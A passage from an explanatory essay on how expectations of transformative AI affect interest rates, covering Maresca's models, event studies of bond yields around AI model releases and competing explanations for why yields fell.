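With Maresca's parameters, a household initially gives up about a tenth of one year's consumption to own 1% more capital than everyone else. If AI then arrives, the household receives 1% more of all future wages, which is worth about a year's consumption because the model's households are very patient. The gain is ten times what the household gave up, so even a 1% chance that AI arrives in the coming year adds about 10 percentage points to the expected return on capital, before households adjust their saving.

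Bonds do not count towards a household's share of AI labour, so they have to offer a higher interest rate to compete with capital. The table shows Maresca's first-year interest rates for AI timelines based on Cotra's forecasts and for those based on Metaculus forecasts.

| Timeline | θ | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 (no competition) | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
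| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 (no competition) | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Without competition, the one-year rate barely moves, because AI is unlikely to arrive within a year. With competition, it rises to between 10% and 16%, and raising θ above 1 adds little. The Metaculus forecasts give AI a higher chance of arriving in the next few years, so they raise the one-year rate more than the thirty-year rate.

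Interest rates rise in the model even though everyone saves more, which lowers the return that capital earns in production. Households save about 80% of output at first, so they consume very little now and expect to consume far more later. The ordinary Euler equation for bonds still holds, and it gives a high interest rate because consumption starts so low. Without competition, households instead run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years.

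No society has saved close to 80% of its output, and Maresca calls the figure extreme. He also thinks the average household probably does not share the forecasts he uses, and households that expect life to go on as usual would not save more. If people cut their consumption by much less than the model predicts, interest rates would also rise by much less.

The size of the effect also depends on η, which Maresca sets to 1. This gives logarithmic utility, under which 1% more of future wages is worth the same to a household however rich it becomes, even with 30% growth. If η is 2, growth at that pace soon makes extra income almost worthless. In that case, a 1% chance of transformative AI arriving still raises the expected return on capital, but by only about 0.4 percentage points instead of 10.

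The rule that only capital counts matters even more, because it determines whether the interest rate rises or falls. If $100,000 in government bonds gave its owner the same claim on AI labour as $100,000 in shares, the interest rate would equal the return on capital, which falls when everybody saves more. Maresca's rule makes sense if people gain control of AI by owning companies and data centres. It makes less sense if they gain it through political influence, which any kind of wealth can buy, or if AI arrives slowly enough for bondholders to switch into shares.

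### When workers price the bonds

Maresca's 2026 paper, whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution, drops a different assumption, that people are identical. In its model, some people have no access to risky investments, and the safe rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

AI in this model automates most human labour and shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. Workers who own none see their wages threatened and can save only in safe assets. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes the paper's description of these workers, who "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Their demand for safe assets lowers the interest rate. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may consume less even while total consumption rises.

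The Ramsey rule still applies to those people, with their own consumption growth in place of the average. If η is 1, ρ is 1% and they expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, they will accept an interest rate of zero, however fast everyone else is getting richer.

But the rate can stay that low only if the winners borrow little. Someone who expects to be far richer next year would want to borrow at zero, and so would anyone who could invest the money in stocks, which return more than 20% in the model. In a simple example, an economy grows by 11%, from 100 this year to 111 next year. Workers' income falls from 60 to 57, and owners' income rises from 40 to 54. Utility is logarithmic, impatience is 1% and nobody can store output. The interest rate then depends on how much the owners can borrow from the workers.

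| Amount owners borrow | Interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4% |
| 1.2 | 0% |
| 2.0 | 3% |
| 4.3 (as much as they want) | 12% |

If everyone's income grew by 2%, the rate would be 3%. So in this example AI lowers the interest rate only if owners borrow less than 2, or about 5% of their income, which is not a lot. Shareholders can borrow against their shares, and companies such as Meta can borrow on their behalf. But borrowing is risky, and an investor who isn't sure she will be among the winners may not want to borrow heavily, even to buy stocks with a very high expected return.

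If the economy grew by 30% and workers' income still fell to 57, the first three rows of the table would not change, because the workers would face the same prospects. But owners would want to borrow more, and with no borrowing limit the rate would reach 31%.

It is harder to believe that workers would become poorer if growth were that fast. In the example, workers start with 60% of all income. For the interest rate to stay below 3%, their consumption has to grow by less than 2% a year, so after ten years of 11% growth their share must be below 26%. With 30% growth, it must fall to about 5% after ten years and 0.04% after thirty. Even a small tax on the winners, or a modest shareholding in a pension, would make ordinary people much richer than they are today. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), an AI-generated paper, makes a related point about policy, that the case for government transfers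 becomes compelling once growth is large enough to outweigh the costs of redistribution.

Chen's model also suggests that people who already own shares could fear losing out. Investors in the model worry that an AI boom would reduce their consumption, and they can't buy stakes in the private companies that would gain most from it. They buy publicly traded AI stocks as partial insurance, which makes those stocks expensive. If wealthy investors share this fear, then some of the largest bondholders want protection, not just workers with small savings. In the economist Ricardo Caballero's account, even the people who gain from AI could lower the interest rate, because rich households save a large share of their gains.

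Blockworks also quotes Maresca's view that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Most of the difference between them comes from what a worried household can buy. A household that can buy capital competes for it and will hold bonds only at a high interest rate, while one that can buy only safe assets bids up their prices and pushes the rate down. It is hard to argue that most savers are shut out of owning capital, because many households in rich countries already own shares through pension funds and anyone with a little money can buy an index fund. But many people own few assets and keep their savings mostly in bank accounts. They are more exposed to automation than shareholders are, but have much less money to move the price of a thirty-year bond.

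Long-term yields could stay low even if most bondholders owned shares, as long as they were unsure whether they would gain from a boom. Suppose η is 1 and a saver thinks a boom is equally likely to make her extremely rich or to halve her consumption. The two outcomes have opposite effects on how much she values a bond, and these cancel, as they did for extinction and a halving of consumption, so she will pay the same price whether she thinks the chance of a boom is 5% or 95%.

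## How have bond yields moved around AI model releases?

In theory, good news about AI could raise or lower interest rates, depending on who expects to gain and what they can buy. Several researchers have therefore studied how bond yields moved when AI companies released new models. In the most thorough of these studies, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell, the opposite of what the consumption-smoothing argument seems to predict.

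### Thirty releases

Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so the change around a single release is almost no evidence about AI. An event study averages the changes around many releases, so the effects of other news mostly cancel out if that news is no more likely to arrive near a release than at any other time. The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 release dates between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies that most often led a popular ranking of chatbots.

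Andrews and Farboodi measure the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and again with 30 days on each side. They start before the release because news can leak. For example, the evaluation group METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public. On average, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

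The study used Metaculus forecasts to identify which releases were good news. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, while the changes around the 13 were small and statistically insignificant.

There are so few releases that the tests have to work in small samples. One test picks random trading days, with the same number in each year as there were real releases, and repeats this 5,000 times to see how often chance produces an equally large change. Another keeps the real release dates but shifts the history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for one company's release prompting another's, but can use only releases up to early July 2025. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect, adjusted for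 the number of bonds tested.

| Test | All releases, 15 days | All releases, 30 days | "Faster" releases, 15 days | "Faster" releases, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |

### Taken at face value, investors became more pessimistic

Andrews and Farboodi infer changes in investors' beliefs from real forward rates for loans that start ten years after a release. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release compared with other dates. Investors may have lowered the yearly chance they assign to either extinction or a post-scarcity economy by 0.098 points, since that chance raises the interest rate one for one. Or they may have lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by half as much, 0.049 points, because each point of growth adds two points to the rate when η is 2.

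Greater uncertainty about long-run growth could also lower yields, but it should lower distant forward rates more than near ones. Andrews and Farboodi find no such pattern and conclude that uncertainty played very little role. But their test detects only uncertainty about long-run growth. A higher risk of yearly slumps, or of losing one's job to AI, would lower all these forward rates about equally and would show up in their results as lower expected growth. That risk is a serious alternative explanation, because Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, finds that newspaper coverage of uncertainty about AI rises sharply around the time of notable AI developments.

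Andrews and Farboodi doubt the literal reading. It assumes complete markets and a particular form of utility, and it implies very large changes in beliefs. Over 30 releases, expected yearly growth would have fallen by a total of 1.47 percentage points, or the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. If the change was in expected growth, an investor who expected 2% in 2022 would expect about 0.5% by the end of 2025, provided nothing between releases changed her mind. If it was in the chance of an extreme outcome, investors in 2022 must have put that chance at 2.9% a year or more, about the same as in Cotra's forecast, and then given up most of that belief while forecasters were becoming more confident about AI.

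### Other reasons for yields to fall

If the people who buy safe bonds expect AI to make them poorer, good news about AI will make them save more. The model posted on Marginal Revolution works this way. It produces a small fall in yields at every maturity, which resembles what happened around releases. There is no direct evidence on what bond buyers expect for their own consumption, but share prices suggest that releases create winners and losers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1% in the three days around 29 releases of leading models. The gap was about 0.3% around 36 other releases.

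A second explanation is that the winners save most of what they gain. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI takes over workers' tasks and shifts income to the owners of capital, who value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

r = ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their desire for it. If ρ is 4% and θW rises from 1 to 3, the rate falls from 2% to 1%. During the boom itself, though, firms' demand for investment raises the rate. Caballero suggests that long yields fall around releases because investors foresee the low rate at the end.

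This explanation fits long-term bonds better than short-term ones. If a boom comes first, yields on bonds that mature during it should rise. But Andrews and Farboodi find that inflation-linked yields fell most at short maturities around the "faster" releases. They also find no unusual movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares over their 30-day windows, so it is unclear whether releases made investors richer overall.

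The third explanation is that AI makes American government debt safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron make this argument in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 post in the newsletter The Two Cents. Faster growth raises tax revenue, while much government spending depends on the number of older people or on yearly decisions by Congress. By official estimates, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, but its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion.

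Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of existing debt by $1.3 trillion and lower nominal yields by about 0.7 points, though the notes to their post put the fall in yields at about one point. In an earlier version of the event study, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around the 17 releases. If the 0.7-point estimate is right, an increase of little more than 0.01 points in expected growth would be enough to explain that fall.

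The premise is plausible. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that Treasury bonds are no longer as safe as regulators assume and that they lose value on bad fiscal news. But the gain to bondholders depends on what politicians do with the money. Kung and colleagues acknowledge that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the late-1990s surpluses within a few years. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes modelling by Yale's Budget Lab in which AI improves the public finances less if the government supports workers who lose their jobs.

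The market evidence for this explanation is weak. If investors thought default had become less likely, the price of insurance against it should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi find that the price of five-year insurance on US government debt mostly moved no more than it did on random dates. Safer government debt should also widen the gap between corporate and government yields. That gap narrowed slightly around the "faster" releases and widened around the "slower" ones, although news about AI could also have changed how risky the companies were. Expected inflation, which should fall on good fiscal news, fell more consistently around the "slower" releases.

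None of the three explanations accounts for why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news was not really bad. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose even around the "slower" releases, by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the "faster" ones. But almost all of those increases came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast neared its maximum.

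### Open and closed models

The four companies' main models are all closed, so customers can use them only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* compares 24 closed releases with 23 open ones between late 2022 and August 2025, and finds that yields moved in opposite directions around the two kinds of release. The table shows the change in thirty-year yields, in percentage points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after.

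| Thirty-year bond | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury | −0.13 to −0.18 | +0.11 to +0.15 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Inflation-linked | −0.07 to −0.10 | +0.07 to +0.09 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

When Björkegren pools all 47 releases, the effect on yields is close to zero. The rise in yields around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some of his tests he cannot distinguish it from the general trend. The difference between open and closed releases is more robust. He finds no similar split by how good the model was, how far it lagged behind the best one, or whether an open model was Chinese.

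AI's capabilities alone don't easily explain this, because open and closed models use much the same technology. Differences in who profits may explain it better. A closed model is expected to bring large gains to a few companies, which could increase saving by the rich and by workers who expect to lose out. An open model lets many more firms build their own systems, and they may borrow to do so, which would raise interest rates.

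But investors can learn different things from different open-weight releases. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, compares share prices after two Chinese open-weight releases. After DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, probably because the model's low reported costs made investors doubt future demand for chips. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, cost about as much to use as leading models. After its release, Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while the rival Chinese developer Zhipu AI fell 35%. Taboga warns that companies also reported earnings during both periods, and that the war between the United States and Iran escalated again during the second.

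### Could it be chance or other news?

There are few releases, and their windows overlap heavily. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so with 30 trading days on each side, the average trading day that year was in about four windows. That left few days outside any window for comparison. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but it works fully only if every release affects yields in the same way.

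The result also depends on the length of the window. Across all 30 releases, larger shifts towards earlier AI tended to accompany larger falls in the ten-year real yield, with a rank correlation of 0.61 when the window covers 15 days on each side of the release. With 30 days on each side, the correlation drops to 0.22 and is no longer significant. A longer window adds noise that could hide a real effect, but the evidence would be stronger if it did not depend on this choice.

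Yields also start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Outside testers get early access, but two or three weeks is a long time for bond investors to be ahead of the public. Björkegren notes that a betting market on GPT-5's release date began to move only four days before the launch. With windows of five days on each side, he finds a smaller gap between open and closed releases.

Other news may have caused some of the early fall. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into government bonds. Three more releases came in November and early December 2023, when yields were falling quickly because investors had begun to expect interest rate cuts. Andrews and Farboodi find that leaving out any one, two or three dates does not change the direction of the result for "faster" releases, though some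 omissions make it statistically insignificant. The direction also stays the same when they adjust for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

The best evidence against chance is that the pattern continued. The 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. When they added the 2025 releases, they found that yields had again fallen around the "faster" ones.

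Rates also fell around releases in newer work that uses short windows. PIMCO, a large bond investor, added up the changes in a real forward rate for years five to ten on 43 release days since January 2023. The rate fell by about one percentage point in total on those days and rose by about two points in total on all other days. If the rate typically moves by 0.06 points a day, 43 random days would produce a total change of at least one point only about once in a hundred tries. However, PIMCO reports no such test, and it sells bond funds, so it has an interest in finding that AI is good for bonds.

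Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) find that AI news does not explain the recent rise in the American natural rate. This gives no support to the idea that such news has been raising yields, though it does not show whether the news lowered them. Event studies can still miss slower effects, such as any rise in yields from heavy borrowing by AI companies, because that borrowing does not follow the timing of model releases. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) discusses whether such borrowing has pushed yields up.

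### What falling yields do to the consumption-smoothing argument

A single release should barely move yields if the argument is right. Suppose a release raises the chance of transformative AI within thirty years from 10% to 11%. The formula for the largest possible rise then gives 0.04 percentage points for the thirty-year yield. A fall of 0.1 points is therefore compatible with consumption smoothing still working. It suggests that, for news of this size, something else lowers yields by more than consumption smoothing raises them. Whether the same would hold for much bigger news depends on what that other effect is.

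If investors became more pessimistic about growth, or less worried about extinction, the argument still holds. Low yields would still mean that investors expect neither a boom nor extinction, and each release would have made them think one or the other less likely.

The argument is weakest if bond buyers expect to lose from AI. Yields could then stay low or fall further even as everyone became convinced a boom was coming, as long as the winners borrowed little and the losers' share of income shrank quickly.

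If the rich save their gains, the effect of an expected boom on a bond's yield depends on when the bond matures. In Caballero's model, each additional percentage point of growth in the owners' consumption still raises the interest rate by one point, and the rate is low only after growth has slowed. A very long bond could therefore have a low yield even if investors expected a boom, but low yields on bonds that would mature during the boom would still be evidence that investors did not expect one.

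Safer government debt would weaken the argument least. Kung and colleagues themselves assume that faster growth eventually raises real interest rates about one for one, which cancels roughly half of the bondholders' gain in their example. The extra yield that investors demand for fiscal risk also cannot fall below zero. If it is now one percentage point, better public finances can lower yields by at most one point, far less than a confidently expected boom would raise them. But even a modest improvement in public finances could completely hide the effect of a 10% chance of a boom in twenty years.
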